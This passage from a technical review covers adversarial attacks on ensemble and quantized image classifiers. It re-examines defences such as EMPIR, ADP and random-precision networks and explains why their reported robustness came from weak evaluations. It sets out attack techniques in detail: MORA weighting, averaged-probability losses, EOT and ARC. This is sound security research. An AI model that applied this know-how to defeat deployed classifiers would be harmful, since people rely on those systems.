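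### MORA

Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, concentrate the attack on the members that matter most at each step. Their attack first replaces each member's vote with a smooth version, where z is the member's list of logits and τ is a temperature:

soft vote = softmax(z / τ)

At a low temperature this is almost a real vote, and at a high temperature it changes gradually as the logits change.

The attack then computes each member's lead kₘ, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. A negative lead means that the member is already wrong. The ensemble has a lead k_E of its own, computed from the combined outputs. Each member's weight is

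λₘ = ∂k_E / ∂kₘ if kₘ > 0, and 0 otherwise

Yu and colleagues describe this as weighting members by "ease of attack". A member gets a large weight if a small drop in its lead would greatly reduce the ensemble's lead, and no weight once the attack has fooled it. With two classes, the weight is proportional to p(1 − p), where p comes from the softened output. At τ = 1, a member with a lead of 1 gets over 4,000 times the weight of a member with a lead of 10. At τ = 10, the member with the larger lead gets about four fifths of the other's weight. The main text gives τ = 0.1 for the soft vote, but according to the appendix, the experiments used τ = 5 for averaged probabilities and τ = 10 for votes, because higher values can help the attack converge.

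The loss mixes the weighted sum of the members' logits with the ensemble's output z_E:

loss = cross-entropy( β · norm(Σ λₘzₘ) + (1 − β) · norm(z_E) )

Here norm divides a list of scores by the correct class's lead, so the lead becomes 1 and the softmax is unlikely to saturate. The attack treats the weights and this divisor as constants when it computes the gradient. It then takes PGD steps with momentum, which go from large to small, and stops as soon as the ensemble is wrong. It runs 100 steps for each of five values of β between 0 and 1. The strongest version runs another 100 steps for each of the nine wrong classes.

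Yu and colleagues tested ensembles of small full-precision ResNets on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percent accuracy of the eight-member ensembles at ε = 0.01. The first number in each pair is the accuracy under PGD with 500 steps in total, and the second is the accuracy under the strongest version of MORA.

| Training method | Averaged probabilities | Majority vote | Averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|
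| ADP | 9 → 1 | 13 → 2 | 4 → 2 |
| GAL | 53 → 27 | 50 → 20 | 54 → 31 |
| DVERGE | 59 → 56 | 54 → 46 | 61 → 60 |
| TRS | 18 → 16 | 15 → 11 | 19 → 18 |

GAL ensembles appeared roughly twice as robust under PGD as under MORA. PGD also overestimated the robustness of DVERGE ensembles, especially smaller ones. A three-member DVERGE ensemble that averaged its members' probabilities had 44% accuracy under PGD and 25% under MORA.

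The combination rule explains part of the difference between attacks. When GAL averaged logits, AutoAttack and MORA both left 31% accuracy. When it averaged probabilities, AutoAttack left 37% and MORA left 27%. PGD was unreliable even with averaged logits, leaving 54% accuracy.

None of these ensembles was robust at the perturbation limits most papers use. At ε = 0.03, MORA reduced the accuracy of every ensemble to below 5%, including the three- and five-member versions. Adding adversarial training to DVERGE made it more robust, but using more members then made it less so. With averaged probabilities, accuracy under attack at ε = 0.03 fell from 43% with three members to 39% with eight.

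### Fooling an ensemble while most members are right

Yu and colleagues found that fooling three of eight members was often enough to fool an ensemble that averaged probabilities, and two of eight was often enough when it averaged logits. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, three members give the correct class leads of 2, 2 and −5 logits. Two members are right, but the leads sum to −1, so averaging the logits gives the wrong class. One badly fooled member can shift the sum by any amount.

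Averaging the members' probabilities limits how much one member can change the result, because a probability can't fall below 0. If two of three members are 99% sure of the correct class, the average probability for that class is at least 0.66 whatever the third member outputs. A minority can therefore override a majority under this rule only if the majority is unsure.

A majority vote is harder to fool in this respect, because the attack has to change at least half the votes. Yet Yu and colleagues were surprised to find that voting was usually the least robust rule in their tests. One possible reason is that voting discards the members' confidence. An attack on an ensemble of eight can succeed by pushing five members just past the decision boundary. If the ensemble averaged logits instead, the other three could still decide the result.

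### Attacks that had not converged

Tramèr and colleagues found a simpler explanation for ADP's apparent robustness. Its designers had reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01 for an ensemble of full-precision ResNets. Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the training method that would mask gradients, but noticed that the attacks had used only ten steps of size ε/10. They started from the designers' code and strengthened the attack one change at a time.

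| Change to the attack | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48.4 |
| Steps three times as large | 26 |
| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| Three random starts per image | 7 |
| Boundary attack added | 5 |
| Boundary attack repeated on the remaining images | 0 |

Ten steps of ε/10 can move a pixel by at most ε. BIM starts from the unaltered image, so it can just reach +ε or −ε, but PGD starts from a random point, and a pixel that starts at +ε/2 cannot reach −ε. This may explain why BIM often beat PGD in the original evaluation, a result that Tramèr and colleagues considered odd.

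The boundary attack, by Brendel and colleagues, starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original, so it can succeed where PGD fails. BIM, PGD and MIM are similar enough that if one fails, the others probably will too, so testing all three adds little.

Gradient masking did contribute to the reported robustness of another full-precision ensemble, by Verma and Swami, which uses error-correcting codes. Each class has a codeword of zeros and ones, and each member predicts one digit. The ensemble outputs the class whose codeword is closest to the members' predictions, so a few wrong digits need not change the answer. Its reported accuracy under attack was 57% at ε = 0.031 and nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. The second figure is a clear sign that the attack missed adversarial examples, because an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey.

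Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to the calculation that combined the members. It applied a sigmoid to each member's output, then a logarithm and a softmax, and the attack's loss took another logarithm. This sequence is numerically unstable. They removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and switched to Carlini and Wagner's logit-based loss, which brought accuracy below 20%. Targeting each wrong class in turn, with five random starts and a check for success after every step, brought accuracy below 5%.

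### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence

The 2024 defence "Ensemble everything everywhere" combines predictions from several layers of one full-precision network instead of several networks. It gives the network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and combines the layers' scores with a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers from all of that class's scores. It then outputs the third-highest resulting score for each class.

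In *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence from its released code and measured 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. PGD with 500 steps reduced this to 54%. They then replaced CrossMax with a plain average while making the examples and tested them on the real defence, which reduced accuracy to 33%, the largest drop from any single change. Averaging the gradient over the defence's random choices reduced it to 28%, and more steps, more averaging and a better loss reduced it to 11%. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, accuracy fell from 48% to 14%. These figures come from 100 images per dataset, so each is uncertain by a few points.

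Attacking the averaged version even produced a higher loss on the real defence than attacking the real defence directly. An evaluator can test a quantized ensemble the same way, by replacing its combination rule with a smoother one, making adversarial examples on that version, and counting only those that fool the original ensemble.

The first version of the re-evaluation had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the limit, and Zhang and colleagues corrected the results in February 2025. They now recommend saving the adversarial examples to disk and checking them with a separate program.

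### Do more members help?

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that the chance of a wrong majority vote falls exponentially with the number of members in an ensemble, if each member usually resists the attack and the members fail independently. For example, if an attack fools each member 30% of the time, it fools a majority of three about 22% of the time and a majority of nine about 10% of the time. A weaker version of the proof allows for some correlation. But independence is least plausible for the most important attack, in which the attacker optimizes one example to fool all the members together.

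He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested such an attack on a defence that relies on agreement. It combines one general classifier of handwritten digits with specialists that each cover some of the digits. The attack adds up the members' penalties and minimizes

‖δ‖² + c · Σ fⱼ(x + δ)

where the sum runs over the general classifier and every specialist that covers the target digit. He and colleagues found an example for every image that made all of these members output the target digit with high confidence. The average L2 size of the change was 3.87, only 6% more than for a single classifier at similar confidence. This is essentially the attack missing from Bernhard and colleagues' tests of their agreement filter, though the members here had full precision.

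They also combined three detectors of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and rejected an image if any detector flagged it. Getting past all three took an L2 change of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for an undefended network, but the change was still invisible. Adversarial examples made to evade one detector also evaded another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

Making each member more robust can even increase transfer between members. A network's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in the input, so a low constant should make the network harder to attack. In *LOTOS*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) trained ensembles of three full-precision ResNet-18s with a cap on each layer's constant. As they lowered the cap, each member became more robust, but a larger share of adversarial examples transferred between members.

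They prove a related bound. If the losses of networks F and G have Lipschitz constant L, then for examples made on F,

|average loss of F − average loss of G| ≤ 2Lε + their difference on unaltered images

A small L therefore forces the two networks to respond similarly to the attack. This doesn't prove that transfer must rise, because a small L also limits the damage to F, so the main evidence for a rise is the experiment. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, repeats the finding and notes that higher transfer is useful for removing the influence of chosen training data from a network.

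Their remedy, LOTOS, penalizes ensemble members when their corresponding layers respond strongly to the same directions. The table shows percentage accuracy on adversarial CIFAR-10 examples made on separately trained surrogate models.

| Training | One network | Three members | Nine members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.1 | 16.4 | 17.0 |
| Capped layers | 26.2 | 26.4 | 27.5 |
| Capped layers with LOTOS | – | 32.2 | 45.1 |

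An ensemble of nine ordinary networks, all trained the same way, did barely better than a single network. LOTOS helped much more, but only against transferred examples. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used white-box attacks to measure transfer between pairs of members, not to attack the whole ensemble.

Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, leave the same gap. They trained the members of a full-precision ensemble with different amounts of noise and added noise at test time, with the stated aim of obfuscating gradients. They attacked one member at a time and report a 46% attack success rate across the ensemble on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, compared with 60% for an earlier ensemble. An attack on all members together, averaged over the noise, could succeed much more often.

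Their other result comes from randomized smoothing, which doesn't depend on any attack. The method classifies many noisy copies of an image and calculates, with high statistical confidence, an L2 distance within which the most common answer cannot change. A change of 0.03 to every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 size of about 1.66. At the highest noise level, the ensemble was provably correct out to a distance of 1.5 on 15% of images and 1.75 on 10%. Since 1.66 lies between those distances, the guarantee at ε = 0.03 covers between 10% and 15% of images, far fewer than the 54% suggested by the failed attacks.

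Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measure the diversity of a group of models by counting how many different perturbations of an image an attacker needs to fool a given share of them. For an ensemble, it matters most whether one perturbation can fool enough members at once. Their method can only overestimate the number needed, so a weak attack makes a group look more diverse than it is.

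On MNIST, attacking groups of networks with different architectures took more perturbations than attacking groups whose networks differed only in their initial weights. Training 20 varied networks on the outputs of one teacher network reduced the number of perturbations needed, although attacks on individual networks succeeded about as often as before. Quantized copies of one network also have a common origin and may share weaknesses in the same way, but these experiments did not test that.

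### Mixing precisions

The problems with votes and averages arise after the members produce their outputs, so they apply equally to quantized ensembles. But MORA and A-GD need a gradient from every member, so the attacker must first use the straight-through estimator for members with rounded activations.

Gradient domination may be worse when members differ in precision, because saturated logits can shrink a 1-bit member's gradient to zero, as happened in Gupta and Ajanthan's networks. Ravikumar and colleagues observed domination in their ensemble of a full-precision network, one with 1-bit inputs and one with 2-bit inputs. In the image they plotted, the averaged gradient had almost the same signs as the full-precision member's.

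A-GD removes the differences in size between the members' gradients, but gives an inaccurate straight-through gradient the same influence as an accurate one. The attacker can instead scale each member's logits separately, as PGD++ does for a single network. Scaling can't change a majority vote, but it can change the decision of an ensemble that averages probabilities, so the attacker must confirm each success on the unscaled ensemble.

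Under A-GD at ε = 0.01, Ravikumar and colleagues' ensemble was 8.43 times as robust as its full-precision member but only 1.30 times as robust as its 1-bit-input member. Most of the gain therefore came from rounding the input. Some of that gain may be real, because a change this small pushes few pixels across the 1-bit rounding threshold.

Results from He and colleagues suggest that a weak attack can also exaggerate the benefit of rounding the input. On CIFAR-10 images rounded to 3 bits, their attack needed an average L2 change of 0.945, compared with 0.214 without rounding. They then attacked a detector that compares the network's outputs for the original, rounded and smoothed images. To pass the detector, an adversarial example must usually still fool the network after rounding, yet the average change fell to 0.601, so the attack on rounding alone had missed smaller changes that worked.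 When attacking the detector, they took gradients only from the original and smoothed images and used the rounded image just to check for success. An attacker can treat a quantized ensemble member the same way when its gradients are poor.

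## What happened when the mixed-precision ensemble EMPIR was attacked again?

Sen and colleagues presented EMPIR at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020. For all three of their datasets, they chose an ensemble of one full-precision member and two low-precision ones that decided by majority vote. For CIFAR-10, one low-precision member had 4-bit weights and 2-bit activations, and the other used 2 bits for both. The three members had the same small architecture but started training from different random weights.

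The extra running time depends on how much faster the hardware handles low-precision numbers:

time = M + Σ (speed of 32-bit operations / speed of kᵢ-bit operations)

Here M is the number of full-precision members, kᵢ is the bit-width of the i-th low-precision member, and the result is a multiple of the time one full-precision network takes. If low-precision operations run ten times as fast, two low-precision members add 20% of that time. Sen and colleagues considered only ensembles that added less than 25% to both time and storage.

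EMPIR's designers expected the low-precision members to make the ensemble robust, because in their MNIST tests, networks with fewer bits were more accurate under the FGSM attack. This is weak evidence, since rounding can make FGSM fail even when the network is not robust.

### Where the reported gain came from

Sen and colleagues used four white-box attacks from CleverHans, a library of attack code. On CIFAR-10, FGSM, BIM and PGD had a perturbation limit of ε = 0.1, and BIM and PGD took 40 steps of size 0.01. The Carlini-Wagner attack ran for 50 iterations. The table gives their reported accuracy in percent. The last column gives each attack's contribution to the average gain, which is its own gain divided by four.

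| Attack | Full-precision network | EMPIR | Gain | Contribution to average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.54 | 72.56 | −1.98 | – |
| Carlini-Wagner | 13.38 | 48.51 | 35.13 | 8.8 |
| BIM | 11.97 | 24.59 | 12.62 | 3.2 |
| FGSM | 10.28 | 20.45 | 10.17 | 2.5 |
| PGD | 10.69 | 13.55 | 2.86 | 0.7 |
| Average of the four | 11.58 | 26.78 | 15.20 | 15.2 |

The paper's headline result for CIFAR-10 is an average gain of 15.2 points, more than half of which comes from the Carlini-Wagner attack. Under PGD the gain is less than 3 points. An attacker can choose the attack, so the lowest accuracy in each column matters more than the average. By that measure, EMPIR gains about 3 points (13.55% against 10.28%).

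EMPIR's 48.51% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack is little evidence of robustness. As Tramèr and colleagues note when discussing a different defence, an attack with no perturbation limit should always succeed eventually. Here the attack stopped before finding an adversarial example for nearly half the test images. It ran for only fifty iterations, which is very few because it also has to tune its constant c. Tramèr and colleagues thought even 1,000 iterations was on the low side when they examined the ensemble defence ADP.

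Another bad sign is that EMPIR was 11 percentage points more accurate on CIFAR-10 under BIM than under PGD, although the two attacks differed only in PGD's random start. The gap was larger for an MNIST version of EMPIR whose members had been trained on FGSM examples. Its accuracy was 33.16% under BIM and 5.17% under PGD. Despite the PGD result, its average over the four attacks was 51.21%, the highest for any MNIST system in the paper.

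On ImageNet, PGD took only five steps of 0.01, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.05 from its random starting point, half the limit. It still reduced accuracy to 11.76%, while BIM with 40 steps reduced it only to 20.67%. BIM probably got stuck near the unaltered image.

The way Sen and colleagues selected their ensembles may have made the problem worse. Among the configurations within their limits on resource use and lost accuracy, they reported the one with the highest average accuracy under these four attacks. This method tends to select configurations on which the attacks work badly, whether or not those configurations are robust.

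Their experiment with different mixtures of members also fits poorly with the idea that low precision makes the ensemble robust. Under FGSM on MNIST, three full-precision members kept 31% accuracy and three low-precision members kept 56.9%, as they expected. But one full-precision and two low-precision members kept 67.06%, so accuracy was about 10 points higher when a supposedly fragile member replaced a supposedly robust one. The bit-widths may have differed between these ensembles, which could have affected the comparison. The mixture may also have made the gradient less useful to the attack.

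### A gradient for a majority vote

A majority vote has no useful gradient, so at each step the attack by Sen and colleagues instead averaged the gradients of only those members that had voted for the winning class. Tramèr and colleagues found that the code already handled the rounding inside each member with an estimate like BPDA, so the attack could get gradients through the quantized members. Its weakness was more likely in how it combined those gradients.

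One possible problem is that the set of members whose gradients are averaged changes abruptly. Suppose the correct class is "cat" and the members vote cat, cat and dog. The attack uses the gradients of the first two and ignores the third. If it changes the second member's vote to "horse", the vote is a three-way tie. If the tie-break picks "cat", the next gradient comes from the first member alone, and the attack does nothing to stop the other two from switching back to "cat" while it tries to change the first member's vote. An attack that keeps only the image from its last step can therefore lose a successful image it found earlier. Nobody has measured how often this happened with EMPIR.

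Tramèr and colleagues used all three members at every step. They averaged the members' probabilities for each class i,

f̂(x)ᵢ = ( f₁(x)ᵢ + f₂(x)ᵢ + f₃(x)ᵢ ) / 3

and ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss of this average. They scored the resulting images on the real ensemble with its majority vote.

Tramèr and colleagues knew that this loss was an imperfect guide to the vote. Suppose two members give the correct class a probability of 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55, while the third gives the correct class 0.99. The vote is wrong, but the average probability of the correct class is 0.63, so the loss suggests that the image is far from being misclassified. If the first two members instead give the correct class 0.55 and the third gives it 0, the average is only 0.37, but the vote is right. They tried the simple loss before designing a better one, and it was enough to reduce accuracy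 on CIFAR-10 to 1.5% at ε = 0.031.

Sen and colleagues had reported 13.55% under PGD at ε = 0.1, a limit more than three times as large. Every image within 0.031 of the original is also within 0.1 of it, so an attacker with the larger limit can use any adversarial example that works at the smaller one. If R(ε) is the true robust accuracy at limit ε, then

R(0.1) ≤ R(0.031) ≤ 1.5%

The first PGD attack therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 12% of the test images, or about 1,200 of the 10,000. This follows from the two published numbers, regardless of why the attack failed. The error is about four times the 2.86-point gain that the table shows for EMPIR under PGD.

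### The same attacks in another library

A later reimplementation in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a different library of attack code, used the trained ensemble members that Sen and colleagues had released. It reproduced both results and also included separate attacks on each member. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent.

| Target | Loss | ε | PGD steps | No attack | After the attack |
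|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | EMPIR's own | 0.1 | 40 | 72.57 | 11.57 |
| Ensemble | Averaged probabilities | 0.031 | 100 | 72.57 | 1.41 |
| 4-bit weights, 2-bit activations | That member's | 0.031 | 100 | 64.55 | 0.98 |
| 2-bit weights and activations | That member's | 0.031 | 100 | 61.80 | 1.06 |
| Full precision | That member's | 0.031 | 100 | 74.54 | 0.02 |

The two attacks differ in their loss and in the number and size of their steps, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from the loss. Too few steps alone is an unlikely explanation, because 40 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by 0.4, enough to cross the whole allowed range twice. Running the new loss for 40 steps at ε = 0.1 would show how much the loss contributed.

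The low-precision members were barely more robust than the full-precision one. Their accuracy under attack was about 1%, compared with almost zero for the full-precision member, and they were 10 to 13 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. Even the 1% may overstate their robustness, because the attack had only approximate gradients for them.

Voting also added very little. The ensemble kept 1.41% accuracy, compared with 1.06% for its best member, a difference of about 35 images in 10,000. Those images may have adversarial examples that the attack missed, since it used a loss that doesn't quite match the vote. Tramèr and colleagues left readers the exercise of finding a better loss that brings the accuracy to zero, or does so at ε = 4/255.

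### The undefended network was under-attacked too

The full-precision member is almost certainly the undefended network in Sen and colleagues' table, because both have 74.54% accuracy on unaltered images. In that table, the network has 10.69% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1. In the reimplementation, the attack reduced its accuracy to 0.02% at less than a third of that limit. This network uses no rounding or voting, so neither can explain why the original attack left more than a tenth of the images correctly classified.

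In the published table, FGSM lowered the undefended network's accuracy slightly more than 40 steps of BIM or PGD did, which was already a warning sign.

The labels may be the reason. The attack moves an image away from the class given by its label. When the user supplies no labels, CleverHans uses the network's own predictions. If the network already misclassifies an image, the attack then moves it away from the wrong class and may move it into the right one, in which case the experimenter counts the image as having survived. Sen and colleagues describe the label in their formula only as the output associated with the image, so it is unclear whether they supplied the true label.

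Their results for undefended networks fit this explanation. All figures are percentages of the test images.

| Dataset | Wrong before the attack | Right after BIM | Right after PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.13 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25.46 | 11.97 | 10.69 |
| ImageNet | 46.77 | 10.81 | 10.30 |

In every row, fewer images were right after the attack than had been wrong before it, so all the images that were right afterwards could be ones the attack had accidentally corrected. This explanation is also consistent with the proportion being highest on MNIST, where a misread digit usually has only one other plausible reading, and lowest on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A direct test would be to count how many of the images that were right after the attack had also been right before it.

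But wrong labels can't fully explain the ensemble's results. The reimplementation used the true labels, and accuracy under attack with EMPIR's own loss was still 11.57%, so that loss was itself weak. The Carlini-Wagner result of 48.51% is also far above the 27.44% of images that EMPIR misclassified before any attack.

The comparison with adversarial training has a similar problem. Sen and colleagues report that EMPIR did better on CIFAR-10 than a network trained on PGD examples, but that network's average accuracy over the four attacks was 11.14%, slightly below the undefended network's 11.58%. The training apparently hadn't helped. It used a perturbation limit of 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Beating that network doesn't show that EMPIR can compete with adversarial training done well.

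A standard attack library such as CleverHans makes coding errors less likely, but researchers still have to choose the right loss for a new kind of ensemble and run enough iterations. High accuracy on a benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is robust, although the library's developers, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), wrote in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that researchers using CleverHans could be assured it did.

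### Transfer remained untested

All of these attacks were white-box. Neither Sen and colleagues nor Tramèr and colleagues tested EMPIR on adversarial examples made with a network outside the ensemble, so their results don't measure how often an attacker without the weights would succeed.

The second attack bears on the idea that a change fooling one member would leave the others correct. The reimplementation overturned the vote, and so fooled at least two members, on about 98% of the images that the ensemble had classified correctly. Changes that fool two members at once therefore exist within ε = 0.031 of nearly every such image, though an attacker with only an outside surrogate might not find them. The trained members are public, so testing whether such an attacker could find them would take little work.

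Tramèr and colleagues re-attacked only the CIFAR-10 ensemble. For the other two datasets, the best available upper limits on accuracy under attack are Sen and colleagues' own PGD results, 17.51% on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and 11.76% on ImageNet at ε = 0.1. Both are probably too high, since the same evaluation overestimated robustness on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues say that any claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive attack to support it, but they explicitly do not claim that the underlying techniques are worthless.

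### How later work treated the result

Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defences before submitting their paper. All but one team acknowledged that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues don't name the team that did not respond, so it is unclear whether Sen and colleagues replied.

Sen and colleagues do not seem to have replied publicly to the attack. They posted the EMPIR paper online on 21 April 2020, about two months after the paper that broke the defence appeared. The posted version has the original numbers and does not cite the attack, and they have not revised it since. Sen's faculty page at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore lists the paper without comment, as publication lists usually do.

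Papers have continued to cite EMPIR, including *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* in 2025. Readers who follow the citation to the original paper will find the 15.2-point gain but won't learn there that a later attack removed nearly all of it.

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, took account of the new attack, using EMPIR as an example of a defence that experts had broken by hand. They built a tool that searches automatically for a suitable combination of attack, loss and changes to the network, and tested it on 24 defended networks, but not on EMPIR. The search chose losses based on differences between logits more often than cross-entropy. Both PGD attacks on EMPIR used cross-entropy, so a logit-difference loss is an obvious next thing to try on the 1.4% of images that survived.

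## Does choosing the precision at random make an attack harder?

EMPIR runs all three of its members on every image, whereas a random-precision defence runs only one version of the network, at a bit-width picked at random each time. It therefore needs no more computation than a single network, and the attacker cannot know which version will classify the image.

*Double-Win Quant* (2021), by Yonggan Fu and colleagues, proposed choosing the precision at random as a defense at the machine-learning conference ICML. Fu and colleagues rounded an adversarially trained network to several precisions and found that adversarial examples made at one precision transferred poorly to the others. They then chose the precision at random during both training and use, and reported much better robustness than at full precision.

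A companion paper, *2-in-1 Accelerator* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), describes a closely related method that uses one set of weights. Each training step draws a bit-width between 4 and 16, rounds the weights and activations to it, makes PGD examples at that precision and trains on them. Each precision has its own batch-normalization statistics, which widens the differences between precisions. This training reduced transfer further, especially at the higher precisions. Rounding to 12 or 16 bits barely changes a network, so at those precisions the separate statistics may matter more than the rounding.

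### Averaging over the draws

The standard answer to a random defence is Expectation over Transformation (EOT). At every step, the attacker computes the gradient for k random draws and moves the image along their average:

g = (1/k) · Σ ∇L(x, y; draw i)

EOT differs from making a finished adversarial example for each draw and averaging the results. A change made for 4 bits and one made for 8 bits may each work while their average fools neither version. The averaging attack stops there, whereas EOT would compute new gradients at that average and continue.

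The random error in the averaged gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. If the defence has only 13 bit-widths, the attacker can run all 13 and compute the average exactly.

An attacker without access to gradients can send the same image several times and average the outputs. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that averaging weakened random defences even when the total number of queries was fixed, so that the attack had fewer steps. In *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), Square Attack with this averaging succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier random defence on CIFAR-10 and 70% against two others.

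Randomness also changes how to score an attack. Suppose a defence picks one of three precisions with equal probability, and the attacker has altered three images. The first fools no precision, the second fools one and the third fools all three. The defence classifies them correctly with probability 1, 2/3 and 0, so its expected accuracy is 56%. A single test run would give either 33% or 67%, depending on the draw for the second image. In general,

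expected accuracy = average over images of [ minimum over allowed δ of Σ αᵢ · (1 if member i is right on x + δ, otherwise 0) ]

where αᵢ is the probability of drawing member i. The minimum stands outside the sum because the attacker must choose one change δ before the draw. If the attacker can resubmit the image, even this figure is too generous. The second image fails on a given try with probability 1/3, but at least once in five tries with probability 87%.

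*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) objects that EOT is a transfer attack, because it optimizes against the average of many random draws and is then tested on a single new one. That is true, but the attacker doesn't know the draw in advance, so the mismatch is part of the defence's protection. The objection matters more if the attacker can predict or fix the random choices.

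### What the random-precision tests measured

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, that Fu and colleagues report for an adversarially trained PreActResNet-18 (a variant of ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10. Bandits is an attack that uses only queries. E-PGD, their adaptive attack, runs PGD on the average output of all the bit-widths.

| Attack | Full precision, 8/255 | Random precision, 8/255 | Full precision, 12/255 | Random precision, 12/255 |
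|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.0 | 82.2 | – | – |
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.2 | 65.2 | – | – |
| Carlini-Wagner (L∞) | 57.9 | 71.4 | 46.7 | 65.6 |
| Bandits | 59.8 | 71.8 | 46.0 | 70.5 |
| E-PGD, 20 steps | 51.2 | 60.1 | – | – |
| AutoAttack | 47.2 | 54.6 | 27.6 | 35.8 |

In every attack except E-PGD, the attacker also drew a bit-width at random. With 13 equally likely bit-widths, the attacker and defence would pick the same one only once in 13 times, so the results for these attacks mostly measure how well adversarial examples transfer from one bit-width to another.

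AutoAttack lowered accuracy more than the adaptive attack, E-PGD, although only E-PGD took all the precisions into account. E-PGD therefore missed some perturbations that fool the model. Random precision improves accuracy by about 7 points under the strongest attack at a perturbation size of 8/255, half the gain measured with ordinary PGD.

Fu and colleagues take the gain under Bandits as evidence against gradient masking. But raising the limit from 8/255 to 12/255 under Bandits lowered the full-precision network's accuracy by 14 points and the random-precision network's by only 1 point, which suggests the attack was failing against the latter. Bandits compares the outputs of successive queries, and random changes of precision can obscure the differences it measures.

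A different weakness of E-PGD is that it attacks the average output of the bit-widths, which the defence never uses. A change that fools 6 of the 13 bit-widths cuts the expected accuracy on that image to 54%, but the average output may still favour the correct class. Running E-PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered accuracy by only 0.06 points, so a longer run of the same attack is unlikely to help.

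### Rounding each value at random

*Improving the Robustness of Quantized Deep Neural Networks to White-Box Attacks* (Farkya, Raghavan and Ziskind, 2023) keeps the bit-width fixed and randomizes the rounding. In the simplest version, a value v between two neighbouring levels b₀ and b₁ rounds up to b₁ with probability (v − b₀)/(b₁ − b₀) and otherwise down to b₀. With levels at 0.333 and 0.667, a value of 0.40 rounds to 0.667 one time in five and to 0.333 the rest of the time, so its average is still 0.40.

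Their own quantizer can round a value to a level several steps away, with lower probability at greater distances. They apply it with 16 levels (4 bits) to the image and again to the features that enter the final classifier. The defence combines the outputs of 16 random copies, so it is a true ensemble. Training rewards features that differ between copies. It also penalizes wide spacing between the feature levels, because otherwise the network amplifies the noise.

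The attack used EOT and differentiated through the random rounding the same way training does. At ε = 0.02 on CIFAR-10, PGD with 16 draws left 53% accuracy, compared with 8% for an ordinary ResNet-18. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 92% to 86%.

The 53% is probably too high, because accuracy fell steadily as Farkya and colleagues gave the attacker more draws. There are also signs that their PGD attack was weak. On the smaller network they built to compare with EMPIR, a one-step attack at ε = 0.1 left 15% accuracy, while PGD left 22%. The ordinary ResNet-18 kept 5.5% accuracy under their strongest PGD attack, although undefended networks usually drop to zero. That 5.5% is smaller than the 8.3% of images the network misclassified before the attack, and the same pattern raised doubts about the labels in EMPIR's evaluation.

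They report 22% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1, compared with 14% for EMPIR, but the 14% is EMPIR's original figure, which Tramèr and colleagues had already refuted.

### Why the exact expected loss can mislead

If the ensemble has only a few members, an attacker can compute the expected loss exactly and run PGD on it. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, call this adaptive PGD and prove that it can still miss adversarial examples. In the linear classifiers they analyse, the gradient of the expected loss is a weighted sum of the members' weight vectors, so each PGD step attacks a blend of the members that the defence may never use.

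A case with two pixels and two equally likely members shows the problem. Let a and b be the changes to the pixels, each at most 0.1 in size, and suppose that a member is right when its score is positive:

f₁ = 0.3 − 3a + b
f₂ = 0.3 + a − 3b

The loss of each member is ln(1 + e⁻ᶠ).

| Change (a, b) | f₁ | f₂ | Expected loss | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 100% |
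| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 100% |
| (0.1, −0.1) | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 50% |

Brightening either pixel raises the expected loss everywhere within the limit. PGD therefore ends at (0.1, 0.1) from any starting point, and the evaluator reports 100% accuracy. The true accuracy is 50%, because (0.1, −0.1) fools the first member. No allowed change fools both members, since f₁ + f₂ is always at least 0.2.

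The failure depends on the size of the scores. If both were ten times larger, (0.1, −0.1) would have the higher expected loss, and PGD could find it from some starting points. Dbouk and Shanbhag's proof uses two members with exactly opposite weights, whose gradients cancel at the unaltered image, so PGD gets stuck there. A random start would usually prevent that, but not the failure in the example above.

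### The ARC attack

Their alternative, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), takes the members one at a time, starting with the most likely. It estimates how far the image is from that member's nearest class border:

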